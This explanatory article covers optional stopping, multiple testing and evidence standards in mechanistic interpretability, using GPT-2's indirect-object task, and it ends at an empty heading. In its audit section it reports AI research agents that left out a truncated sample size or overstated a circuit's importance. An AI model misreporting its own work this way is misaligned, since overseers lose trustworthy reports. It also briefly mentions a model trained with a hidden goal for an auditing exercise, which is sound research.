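# Optional stopping and evidence accounting in mechanistic interpretability

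## How a feature finding is made, and why stopping early can mislead

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. A typical result is a claim about one part, for example that a certain pattern of internal activity represents a person's name. Researchers test such claims by changing something inside the network, running it on a set of prompts, and checking whether the output shifts as the claim predicts.

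These experiments are quick, and researchers often watch the results come in. Someone who sees a convincing result early may well stop there, and someone who sees a promising but thinly supported result may run more prompts. Statisticians call this optional stopping, meaning that the results so far determine when data collection ends. It undermines ordinary significance tests, whose error rates hold only if the amount of data did not depend on what the data showed. Interpretability researchers also choose which of thousands of parts to report on, which causes a related problem. Evidence accounting means tracking how much support a finding still has, given how the researcher decided when to stop and what to report.

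### A sentence about Mary and John

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient to study because it is tiny by current standards. For any text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every word that might come next. Take the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Most people would continue with "Mary", and GPT-2 small also scores "Mary" highest. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. They usually measure success by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". A larger difference means the model favors the right name more strongly.

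The model processes text in twelve layers. At each layer, it represents every word as a list of 768 numbers, called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because it tends to be high for several unrelated kinds of text. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of the 768 numbers, that researchers take to stand for a concept.

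The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that someone trains on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is a number that gives the strength of that feature on the current word. The dictionary often contains tens of thousands of directions for a model of this size. Training pushes the SAE to bring the sum close to x while keeping nearly all the f's at zero, so only a handful of features are active on any one word.

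Suppose a researcher reads the texts on which one of these features is active and finds mostly names on their second appearance, such as the second "John" above. "Repeated name" would be a reasonable label, but so far it rests on a correlation. The model might compute the feature without using it to choose between "Mary" and "John". The researcher has to intervene on the feature to find out whether the model uses it.

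The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's activation to see how the output changes. To ablate the repeated-name feature, the researcher subtracts its term, f times d, from the activations and runs the rest of the model. If the logit difference falls, the feature was contributing to it. Some researchers replace the feature's value with its average instead of removing it, and the two methods can give different results.

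Activation patching goes the other way and tests whether a component can restore a behavior. It needs two prompts. The clean prompt is the one above. The corrupted prompt ends "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer is now "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt but copies in one activation from the clean run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result as a recovery score:

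recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit in the run of that name. If the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run gives −3 and the patched run gives 0, the recovery is 3/6, or one half. A recovery of zero means the patch restored none of the clean behavior, and one means it restored all of it.

Researchers who know which components matter for a behavior can try to assemble them into a circuit, a subset of the model's components that they claim carries out the behavior. The best-known example is the IOI circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2022. They traced the behavior to a few dozen attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. In their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to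 the output.

Claims about features and circuits thus both rest on the average effect, across prompts, of intervening on the model. Asiaee describes the common practice as running a few thousand prompts and interventions and reporting a single number. Researchers watch the results as they go, adjust the set of prompts and look for counterexamples. They might decide after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions whether to continue.

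### Wins, losses and the null hypothesis

Ablating almost any part of a network does some damage, so a fall in the logit difference means little without a comparison. One option is to use a matched control, another feature that is about as active on the same prompts but isn't thought to be connected with names. On each prompt, the researcher ablates the candidate and the control in separate runs and compares the damage. The prompt counts as a win if ablating the candidate lowers the logit difference more, and as a loss otherwise.

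The null hypothesis, the statement we test, is that ablating the feature has no more effect than ablating the control. If it is true and there are no ties, a win is as likely as a loss, so the results on twenty unrelated prompts are like twenty tosses of a fair coin.

The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A one-sided p-value counts only results that favor the candidate, while a two-sided one also counts equally extreme results in the opposite direction. A small p-value means that the data would be surprising if the null were true. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null is true.

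By convention, many fields reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. A type I error is rejecting a null that is true, which here means announcing a feature that matters no more than its control. Testing once at the 5% level keeps the chance of this error at 5% or less. Power is the chance of rejecting the null when it is false. If ablating the candidate has a 75% chance of doing more damage than ablating the control on any given prompt, the test detects the difference 62% of the time with 20 prompts and 89% of the time with 30. A researcher with an unclear result at 20 prompts therefore has a good reason to want more prompts.

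The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among those reported, and it can be much higher than the type I error rate. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 features, of which 50 matter, with 80% power and a 5% type I error rate. The tests will pick out about 40 of the 50 features that matter and about 48 of the 950 that do not, so more than half of the reported findings would be false.

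### Five choices that results can influence

Between the first ablation and the published finding, a researcher makes a number of choices, and at least five of them can depend on the results. In the IOI case they might look like this:

1. When to stop. The researcher checks the ablation results after every batch of prompts and quits once the effect looks solid.
2. Whether to run more. The experiment has ended as intended and the result is encouraging, so the researcher runs a further experiment and pools it with the earlier one.
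3. Which candidate to report. The researcher screens 20,000 features and writes about the one with the largest effect.
4. Which analysis to use. The feature looks better when the measure is the probability of "Mary" than when it is the logit difference, or better after leaving out prompts that the model got wrong.
5. Whether to report at all. The search turns up nothing and the notebook stays in a folder.

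Only the decisions to stop and to run more count as optional stopping. Statisticians call it optional continuation when someone runs a further experiment because of how the earlier ones turned out. *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ly, Boehm and colleagues) gives the example of a reviewer or funding agency that finds the evidence promising and urges the experimenter to collect more. In both cases the results determine how much data goes into a test, whereas choosing a candidate, an analysis or a time to publish based on the results affects which test the reader sees.

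Correcting for optional stopping does nothing for the other four problems, though people often treat all five as one. If a researcher tests 20,000 features that do not matter, each on exactly 200 prompts, and fixes that number beforehand, there is no optional stopping. Up to 1,000 of the features will still come out as significant at the 5% level.

Some kinds of repeated trying are harmless. In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives the example of trying one key after another until one opens the lock. Someone who stops then cannot be wrong about having found a key that works. Repeated trying can mislead when chance alone can produce the result at which one stops, such as a p-value below 0.05.

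### Twenty prompts, then ten more

A researcher tests the repeated-name feature on 20 prompts and gets 14 wins. If the null were true, 14 or more wins would have probability 0.058. This just misses the usual 0.05 threshold, which requires 15 wins on 20 prompts. The researcher adds ten prompts and wins eight of them. The total is now 22 wins in 30, and the formula for 30 prompts gives p = 0.008.

John Ludbrook, a surgeon who wrote about statistics for biologists, describes the same practice in laboratory science in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003). Investigators guess at a sample size, find that the result is "not quite" significant, do a few more experiments, and go on until they reach p = 0.05 or give up. Ludbrook thought they should accept a statistical penalty for this, and reports that experimenters were surprised when he told them so.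 He considered it respectable, however, for investigators who were unsure of their first estimate of the sample size to use the early data to work out how many more subjects they need.

To see how much repeated testing raises the false positive rate, suppose that the null is true and that the researcher tests at 20 prompts and, if the result is not significant, adds ten and tests again. At the first look, the researcher rejects the null with 15 or more wins, which happens 2.1% of the time. At the second look, significance requires at least 20 wins in 30. The researcher can reach that total from several first-look scores, and we can calculate the chance of each route by treating the prompts as fair coin tosses.

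| Wins in the first 20 | Chance of that score | Wins needed in the next 10 | Chance of getting them | Chance of the whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.7% | 6 or more | 37.7% | 1.39% |
| 13 | 7.4% | 7 or more | 17.2% | 1.27% |
| 12 | 12.0% | 8 or more | 5.5% | 0.66% |
| 11 | 16.0% | 9 or more | 1.1% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 17.6% | all 10 | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The routes add up to 3.5%, and the first look adds another 2.1%, so the researcher rejects a true null 5.6% of the time. The nominal rate was 5%, so the extra look raised the error rate only slightly.

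The p-value of 0.008 does need some correction, because it leaves out the chance that the researcher had at the first look. One way to put this right is to count an early rejection as at least as impressive as the final result, and to add up everything that would have looked that good: 15 or more wins at 20 prompts, or a miss followed by 22 or more at 30. The probability is 0.024. That is three times the reported figure and still below 0.05. A reader who learned about the extra ten prompts would have some reason to mark the finding down and no good reason to throw it out. (It is also possible to score the same 30 prompts as the winnings of someone who bets against the null, which removes the need for this kind of correction.)

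The damage is this small for two reasons. The second test reuses the first 20 prompts, so it mostly repeats the first result. And because wins come in whole numbers, the test at 20 prompts cannot have a type I error rate of exactly 5%. The rate would be 5.8% if 14 wins were enough, so the test requires 15, which lowers the rate to 2.1% and leaves room for the error that the second test adds. Measurements on a continuous scale, such as the size of the fall in the logit difference, leave no such gap. Two looks at batches of equal size then produce a type I error rate of 8.3%, according to a table in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*.

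The 5.6% also assumes that the researcher would have given up after 30 prompts. If they would have tried again at 40, the rate is 7.0%, and with one more try at 50 it is 7.7%. The 30 results are the same in every case, but the rate depends on what the researcher would have done if those results had been different. That is hard to check, because often nobody wrote it down and the researcher may not know either.

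### What many looks do

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Charles Rowe calculated the effect of repeated looks in 1969, when doctors were beginning to monitor clinical trials as patients came in. The table below shows how often a researcher who tests at the two-sided 5% level after every new observation rejects a true null at least once. The figures for 10 to 100 looks are theirs, as reprinted by Ludbrook. Those for 2 and 1,000 looks come from the table in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*.

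| Number of looks | Continuous measurements | Wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 8% | – |
| 10 | 19% | 6% |
| 20 | 25% | 11% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

The column for continuous measurements assumes a normal distribution (a bell curve). The false positive rate is lower for wins and losses mainly because the earliest tests cannot produce a false positive. Even five wins in a row give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, so a researcher who tests after every prompt cannot reject the null hypothesis before the sixth.

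Several people have checked these numbers by simulation or reported them independently. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe McPherson's two-page note to doctors, which gave an error rate of nearly 20% for ten looks. A textbook chapter, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, gets 19% from 10,000 simulated trials with a look after each of ten groups of 30 patients. For wins and losses, Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated a test after every observation and found about 14% false rejections by the thirtieth. That simulation is the same length as the previous section's example, 30 prompts, and uses nearly the same test (two-sided instead of one-sided). Its error rate of about 14% with a look after every prompt compares with 5.6% for the researcher in the example, who looks twice.

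The false positive rate depends on how often interpretability researchers check their results. Ly and colleagues put it at about 11% for three looks. For someone who checks at 100, 500 and 1,000 interventions, it may be slightly higher, because checks so far apart share less data. That is about double the nominal rate, which is bad but not disastrous. But if a script updates the p-value after each prompt and the researcher stops as soon as it is significant, they will more likely than not reject a true null within 1,000 prompts. A thousand looks take minutes on GPT-2 small, whereas they would take years in medicine, where each observation is a patient.

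The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where a researcher who keeps testing until the result is significant is certain to reject a true null eventually, even though more data is supposed to bring one closer to the truth.

A running total can track the results, going up by one with each win and down by one with each loss. Under the null, the total is equally likely to go up or down at each prompt, and after n prompts its typical distance from zero is about √n. The test rejects the null when the total is more than 1.96 × √n away from zero. Because this threshold grows at the same rate as the total's typical distance, the chance of being beyond it at any single moment is about 5%, however large n is. More data brings the proportion of wins closer to one half, but the departure from one half needed to reject also shrinks, so the chance of a false alarm does not fall toward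 zero.

Neighboring looks at the data add little new chance of a false rejection, because they share most of their data. *Early Stopping*, a set of lecture notes on experimental design, gives the correlation between the test statistics after j and k equal batches as √(j/k). This is 0.82 for looks at 20 and 30 prompts but 0.1 for looks at 20 and 2,000, so the look at 2,000 is close to an independent test with its own 5% chance of error. A researcher with no limit on data can keep running these nearly independent tests until one gives a false rejection. The chance of avoiding a false rejection is 36% over 20 independent tests and 0.6% over 100, and it approaches zero as the number of tests grows.

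The climb is slow for the same reason. Each nearly fresh test requires many times more data than the one before, so the number of such tests grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. In the column for continuous measurements, each doubling of the number of looks adds about five percentage points. Ly and colleagues simulated 5,000 experiments in which the null was true and tested each one 200 times. In 43% of them, the p-value fell below 0.05 at least once.

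A stricter threshold would take even longer to cross, but no fixed threshold removes the problem. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about random walks, implies that the running total divided by √n will eventually pass any fixed threshold. Statisticians have long known about this problem, which they call "sampling to a foregone conclusion". They disagree about whether it discredits optional stopping or p-values, but they agree on the mathematics.

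Early stopping also distorts the estimated size of an effect. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* includes a simulation of trials of a treatment with a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The simulated researchers looked at the data up to ten times and used a stricter threshold, which kept the type I error rate where it should be. Even so, the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53, about 50% above the true effect. Some of this exaggeration would occur without early stopping, because selecting significant results favors estimates that are high by chance. But the average over all the trials, including those that found nothing, was still 0.45. It would have been 0.35 if every trial had run to its full length. The trials that stopped early did so when chance had pushed the estimate up, and no later data pulled it back down. For the same reason, a recovery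 score from a patching experiment that ended on a good run of prompts will tend to be too high, even when the component does matter.

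## The case for informal practice: exploration, large effects and varied checks

Few interpretability researchers correct for any of this, and some leading ones defend much of the informal practice. They argue that the field is too young to rely on formal tests, that its best results are too striking to be flukes, and that anyone who doubts a result can easily rerun the experiment.

### What researchers report

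A paper on a feature or circuit usually reports an average effect over thousands of prompts, a few hand-picked examples, and several supporting checks of other kinds. Significance tests are uncommon. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers, calls them "fairly rare" in machine learning in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025).

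Two small audits provide some numbers on this. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined what authors offer as support for causal claims in ten papers, chosen to cover four lines of work. A single coder judged all ten. The support was typically the effect of an ablation, the faithfulness of a circuit (how closely it reproduces the model's behavior) or the finding that a feature responds to a single concept. Eight of the ten papers relied at least partly on such a measure without separately stating the assumptions that the causal claim needs. Two coders then classified 30 papers from their titles and abstracts and found clear cases of the same pattern in 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. The coders did not record error bars or sample sizes, so the audit covers the kinds of check that authors use and not their statistics.

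In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) evaluated 30 interpretability projects with an AI system they built, which reads a project's report, reruns its code and fills in a checklist. The most common failure on the checklist's consistency items was a lack of error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for the key results. Their published failure rates imply that at least 13 of the 30 projects had this fault. But AI agents produced 20 of the 30, so the figure is a poor guide to what human researchers do.

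A sample size can easily go unreported. In one of the projects, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's output and the model's, but did not mention that its code had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset the correlation was 0.72, so the shortcut happened to make the result look worse.

### Looking before measuring

The fullest defense of informal work is *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), by Olah and Jermyn at Anthropic. They point out that young sciences tend to start with observation and only later turn to counting. For example, biologists had to discover cells before doctors could use white blood cell counts.

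A significance test compares one hypothesis with another, and Olah and Jermyn think this works well when researchers already know which hypotheses are worth considering. Physicists can design a gravitational wave experiment to decide between general relativity and a specific rival. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed every explanation for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear fusion, because nobody had thought of it. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at a similarly early stage. Researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is the right concept.

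They also distrust single numbers. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same means, standard deviations and correlation but look very different on a graph. They complain that some interpretability papers define a metric, assert that it tracks some property of interest and then measure it with great care, even though the assertion is the weak point. They admit that their own summary statistics misleadingly favored a new way of training sparse autoencoders, which they realized only when they read through the resulting features.

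This is a good reason not to test too early, but a much weaker excuse for not testing a definite claim. Once a researcher writes that ablating the repeated-name feature does more damage than ablating a matched control, the relevant hypotheses are known, and it is fair to ask how likely the result is to be a fluke.

Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides a project into stages with a rising standard of evidence. In exploration, researchers try to learn as much as possible per hour and don't need a hypothesis. In the next stage, understanding, they test specific hypotheses until they have convinced themselves. In the last, distillation, they have to convince a skeptical outsider, which takes "sanity checks, statistical robustness, and strong baselines."

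Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, agrees with Olah and Jermyn that hypothesis testing can mislead during exploration, when the most likely explanation is usually one nobody has thought of yet. Believing something false for a while does little harm at this stage, provided the researcher keeps trying to refute it. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are "basically useless" because researchers skip the skepticism that should come later.

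Optional stopping during exploration does almost no harm if researchers keep exploration separate from testing. They can stop and start as they like, because the exploratory results serve only to suggest a claim, which they then test on new prompts. It becomes a problem when the published average includes the prompts that suggested the claim. Nanda asks authors to keep track of which results came before they formulated a claim and which came after, and considers the earlier ones less impressive. Readers can make that distinction only if the authors report it.

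In December 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind tightened its advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The researchers write that they have found it "easy to fool ourselves" and now want to validate every project on a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), largely trying to improve metrics such as reconstruction error, and concluded that they had learned little from it. They learned more from making predictions that could turn out false. For example, they expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

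They also recommend setting a time limit on exploration in advance. Internally, they aim to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and they advise against extending the limit more than once. This is a kind of stopping rule, but it limits the time spent on a project rather than the number of prompts in a test. They also leave researchers some freedom at the end by letting them choose the proxy task after seeing what they have found.

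How much protection this gives depends on the task. In one that they recommend as an example to follow, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. A lucky run of prompts is unlikely to lead anyone to the right answer. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, however, prefers to explore freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. The DeepMind researchers regard his team as unusually successful, but doubt that most of their readers could safely copy its approach.

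### Patterns too rich for chance

Olah and Jermyn answer the worry about flukes with what they call the signal of structure. Sometimes an observation contains so much detailed pattern that neither noise nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. Hooke could have looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them without weakening this evidence, because selecting among random specks would not produce rows of cells. They make the same case for the connections between curve detectors, units in an image-recognition network that respond to curved lines. When plotted as a picture, the connection strengths form an intricate pattern that noise would not produce.

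The reasoning is sound, and it works as an informal significance test with a very small p-value. It requires that the structure could not have come from anywhere else, and Olah and Jermyn give saliency maps as a case where it might have. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network. They often look richly structured, but much of that structure is the outline of the original image.

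Feature findings can have the same problem. The texts that activate the repeated-name feature show a real pattern, but ordinary text is full of repeated names, so the researcher still needs an ablation. An ablation produces one number, an average over prompts, with no intricate pattern to inspect. Olah and Jermyn trust this kind of evidence least, and it can be a fluke like any other average.

They also expect the argument to weaken with time. Striking patterns are common in a new field because nobody has collected them yet, but those left in a mature field take careful work to disentangle. They concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Nanda is more cautious about hand-picked examples, and asks authors to explain how they chose them and to include some random ones. The exception is a claim that something exists, which needs only one trustworthy example.

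### Effects far beyond the threshold

Someone who stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will usually end up with a p-value only a little below 0.05. But if ablating a feature does more damage than ablating its control on all thirty prompts tested, the p-value is about one in a billion, and peeking at the data is not a serious explanation for a result that strong.

By the same logic, Nanda advises researchers who are exploring to doubt any result that does not reach p < 0.001, because there are so many possible hypotheses. Nanda cites 103 replication attempts in psychology, in which 74% of results with p at or below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

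*Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, a post by a neuroscientist who was training with Nanda, explains why real effects tend to give small p-values. Among studies with 80% power, about a quarter of significant results fall between 0.01 and 0.05, and about two fifths fall below 0.001. When the null is true, four fifths of significant results fall between 0.01 and 0.05.

In the earlier example of 1,000 features, more than half of the findings at the 5% level were false. At the stricter threshold of 0.001, with the same data and two-sided tests, the researcher would find about 16 of the 50 features that matter, along with about one that does not, and would miss the other 34 that matter.

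Nobody seems to have counted how often effects in published interpretability papers reach this size. In the audit by Bai and colleagues, only two of the 30 projects failed a check that the reported effects were clearly more than marginal, which is mildly encouraging. But an effect can look large until someone compares it with a control. In one project, an agent described a circuit as important although ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

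A tiny p-value can also be wrong. The usual formulas assume independent observations, but interpretability data often come in clusters, such as many words from one response or many prompts from one template. *Statistical suggestions* recorded a small language model's activations at every word while it answered 50 exam questions, then trained a simple classifier to tell which answer each word came from. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing, because activations within one answer are so similar. Treating those roughly 10,000 words as independent observations could produce a tiny p-value for almost anything that differed between answers.

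The post gives an example of how pooling data points can mislead. Suppose a researcher looks for a correlation within each of 20 responses and finds it positive in 11 and negative in nine, about what coin tosses would give. If each response contributes 10,000 data points and the researcher pools them, 110,000 points seem to support a positive relationship and 90,000 a negative one, which looks decisive. The author's team had data of this kind and counted responses instead. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20, which would have a probability of about 0.0002 if both signs were equally likely.

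### Running it again

*Statistical suggestions* advises anyone with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 to "just go and collect more data" and aim for p < 0.001. It says there is "little impetus to p-hack" in a field where data are so easy to collect. A psychologist with a borderline result may not have the money to recruit more participants, but an interpretability researcher can usually generate another thousand prompts.

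Taken literally, this is advice to practice optional stopping, but the stricter threshold makes it much safer than stopping at 0.05. At p < 0.001, each look at the data has at most a 0.1% chance of a false positive, so ten looks have at most a 1% chance in total, compared with 5% for a single test at the 0.05 level. The guarantee is weaker for a script that checks after every prompt, and there is no guarantee if the researcher can keep collecting data without limit.

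The error rate also depends on whether the researcher adds the new prompts to the old ones or starts afresh. If they set aside the results that made them curious, run 200 new prompts and test those once, the type I error rate of that test is the stated 5%, whatever happened before. But if they keep rerunning with new prompts until a test succeeds, the chance of a false positive grows. With three attempts, the chance that at least one rejects a true null is 14%, so the paper should report the failed attempts too.

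Testing more prompts on one model cannot show whether a finding holds in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that researchers usually study one trained model and have no agreed basis for extending their claims to others. To see what might generalize, Trott examined attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token (a word or word fragment) in four small Pythia language models, each trained nine times from different random starting values. The heads appeared at about the same point in every run, after roughly two billion tokens of training, but their positions in the network varied more. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output. Still, the consistency across runs is better evidence that such heads are a real category than another thousand prompts on one model would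 be.

### Agreement among unlike methods

Nanda also prefers several different kinds of evidence to many similar experiments. The easier it is to predict a second experiment's result from the first, the less the two differ and the less the second adds. Nanda's team used three kinds of evidence to study a tiny network they had trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). They examined its activations, read its weights and intervened on its internal parts, and all three supported the same account of its algorithm.

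Varied checks can be worth more than one good p-value. Suppose a false claim has a 20% chance of passing any one check. If three checks fail independently, the chance of it passing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all share the same weakness, so that a false claim that passes one passes them all, the chance is still 20%. Ablating a feature and patching it are unlikely to fail independently, because both depend on the same prompts and the same direction in the activations.

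The number of checks the researcher tried matters just as much. Someone who tries ten independent checks on a false claim will have at least three that worked to report 32% of the time. A reader who sees three agreeing methods cannot tell whether seven others were tried and failed. This is the choice of analysis from the list of five in the previous section.

Nanda gives a cautionary example from another study of small networks. Before the team had its main evidence, Nanda used representation theory, a branch of algebra, to work out which algorithm the networks should learn. The evidence then fitted the prediction, and Nanda felt very confident. Other researchers later found that the networks were doing something else, which also involved representation theory. No stopping rule would have caught the mistake, because the prediction came before the evidence and the two explanations were close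 enough to predict much the same results.

### What happened with reused test sets

Machine learning has a reassuring precedent for informal practice. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same few public test sets and kept the changes that raised their scores. The best models might have led because of quirks in those images. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this by building new test sets for two popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

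Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those that had improved most on the old images improved at least as much on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to quirks of the old images, the later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder. In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants can check their scores repeatedly on one dataset but are finally ranked on another. They found little sign of serious overfitting.

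Thousands of people repeatedly used the same test data, and this did less damage than statisticians had feared, partly because the test sets are large. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the measured accuracy of a classifier that is 95% accurate has a standard error of only about 0.2 percentage points. Even the luckiest of 1,000 equally good classifiers would score only about 0.7 points above its true accuracy. Horia Mania and colleagues, also in 2019, added that the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the luckiest one's advantage even smaller.

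A search for features is much more likely to pick a winner that was only lucky. In the earlier example, 20,000 features that do not matter are each tested on 200 prompts. The standard error of each win rate is 3.5 percentage points, and the luckiest feature will win on about 64% of its prompts. Its p-value will be below 0.0001, which easily passes Nanda's threshold. The benchmark researchers were also choosing among models that people had designed to be better, and many of them were, whereas most features in a dictionary have nothing to do with any given behavior.

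Interpretability researchers can test the winning feature on 200 new prompts in a few minutes, whereas Recht and colleagues had to collect and label thousands of new images to find out whether the old results were sound. If the feature does not matter, its win rate on the new prompts will fall back to about 50%.

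## The case for fixed plans: set sample sizes, corrections and preregistration

Retesting a winning feature on 200 new prompts works because the researcher chooses the feature, the number of prompts and the test before seeing any of the new results. Supporters of fixed plans want researchers to run every confirmatory experiment this way. They think the standard statistical methods, most of them decades old, are good enough for interpretability as long as researchers make a plan before they see the data and then follow it.

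### Choosing the number of prompts

For the test that counts wins and losses, the number of prompts depends on the win rate, p, that the researcher wants to be able to detect. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the usual approximation is:

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 cut off the top 5% and top 20% of a standard normal curve, and 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single fair coin toss. Detecting the advantage of a feature that beats its control on 75% of prompts requires 23 prompts, compared with 153 for a feature that wins on 60% and 617 for one that wins on 55%. Halving the gap between the win rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of prompts required.

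This method's weakness is that the researcher has to guess p. Someone who guesses 75% when the truth is 60% will probably have an unclear result after 23 prompts and be unable to add more under the plan. A pilot run helps, provided the researcher leaves its prompts out of the final test. On a model as small as GPT-2, planning for the smallest effect worth reporting and running 617 prompts every time is even easier.

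### A few planned looks

Doctors who run clinical trials sometimes have to stop a trial early because the treatment is harming patients or clearly helping them. Statisticians developed group-sequential designs for this situation. The researcher decides in advance when to look at the data and sets a threshold for each look, so that the chance of a false rejection across all looks is at most 5%. Each look uses up part of that 5%.

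The researcher who tested the repeated-name feature at 20 prompts and again at 30 had a total error rate of 5.6%, slightly above the 5% limit. Raising the threshold at 30 prompts from 20 wins to 21 lowers the rate to 3.3%. The researcher ended with 22 wins, so under this plan they could have rejected the null hypothesis with no further correction. If they had written the plan down beforehand, readers would also have known that no third test was planned.

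There are many ways to divide the budget. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed the same threshold at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed very strict thresholds early on and a nearly normal one at the end. For five evenly spaced looks at continuous measurements, with a two-sided error rate of 5%, the p-value has to fall below these figures:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
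|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Gordon Lan and David DeMets made the idea more flexible in 1983 by having the researcher choose a curve that sets how much of the allowed false positive rate can be used by the time a given share of the data is in. The researcher must fix the maximum amount of data in advance, but not the number or timing of looks, as long as the results don't influence when they look. If the last look gives p = 0.06, the full allowance has been used, and the researcher can't add another hundred prompts under this design.

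### Correcting for the size of the search

Fixing the sample size does not correct for testing the 20,000 features in a dictionary. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, m, and rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most 0.05/m. If each true null has at most a 0.05/m chance of being rejected, the chance of any false rejection among the m tests is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

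For 20,000 features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0000025. In the earlier search on 200 prompts, the best of 20,000 useless features won about 128 times by chance. Meeting the threshold would require 133 wins. A feature with a true win rate of 75% would almost certainly reach that, but one with a true win rate of 60% would reach it only about 4% of the time. The number of prompts needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Detecting a 75% feature with 80% power takes about 110 prompts per feature when there are 20,000 tests, compared with 23 when there is one.

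Researchers who can tolerate a few false findings often prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, which controls the false discovery rate (FDR). They sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

and report the k features with the smallest p-values. Here q is the FDR they are willing to accept. With ten features and q = 10%, the cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.009, 0.021 and 0.038 and the rest are above 0.1, the researcher reports four features. Bonferroni at the 5% level would allow only the one below 0.005.

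The difference is large in the earlier example of 1,000 features, of which 50 matter. With the same data and two-sided tests, the average results would be:

| Rule | Cutoff for p | Features found that matter | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 0.05 | 40 | 48 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR 10% | about 0.002 | 20 | 2 |
| Bonferroni, 5% level | 0.00005 | 5 | 0.05 |

The proof behind Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. This is hard to check for thousands of features tested on the same prompts, but a version for e-values, e-BH, does not need the assumption. Both corrections also require m to count every test the researcher tried. If a researcher tried three metrics on each of 20,000 features, m is 60,000.

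Researchers who split their data don't have to count every test they ran while searching. They explore one part freely and test the chosen features once on the other. If they choose ten features, they correct for ten tests instead of 20,000. The two parts should not share templates, because a quirk of one template could then show up in both.

This practice is spreading in interpretability. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features on 7,063 prompts, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each task, and used another 1,755 prompts to measure the effects of intervening on those features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its 1,200 text sequences to train an SAE, 20% to score the SAE's features and 20% to test them.

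### Three null hypotheses for a circuit

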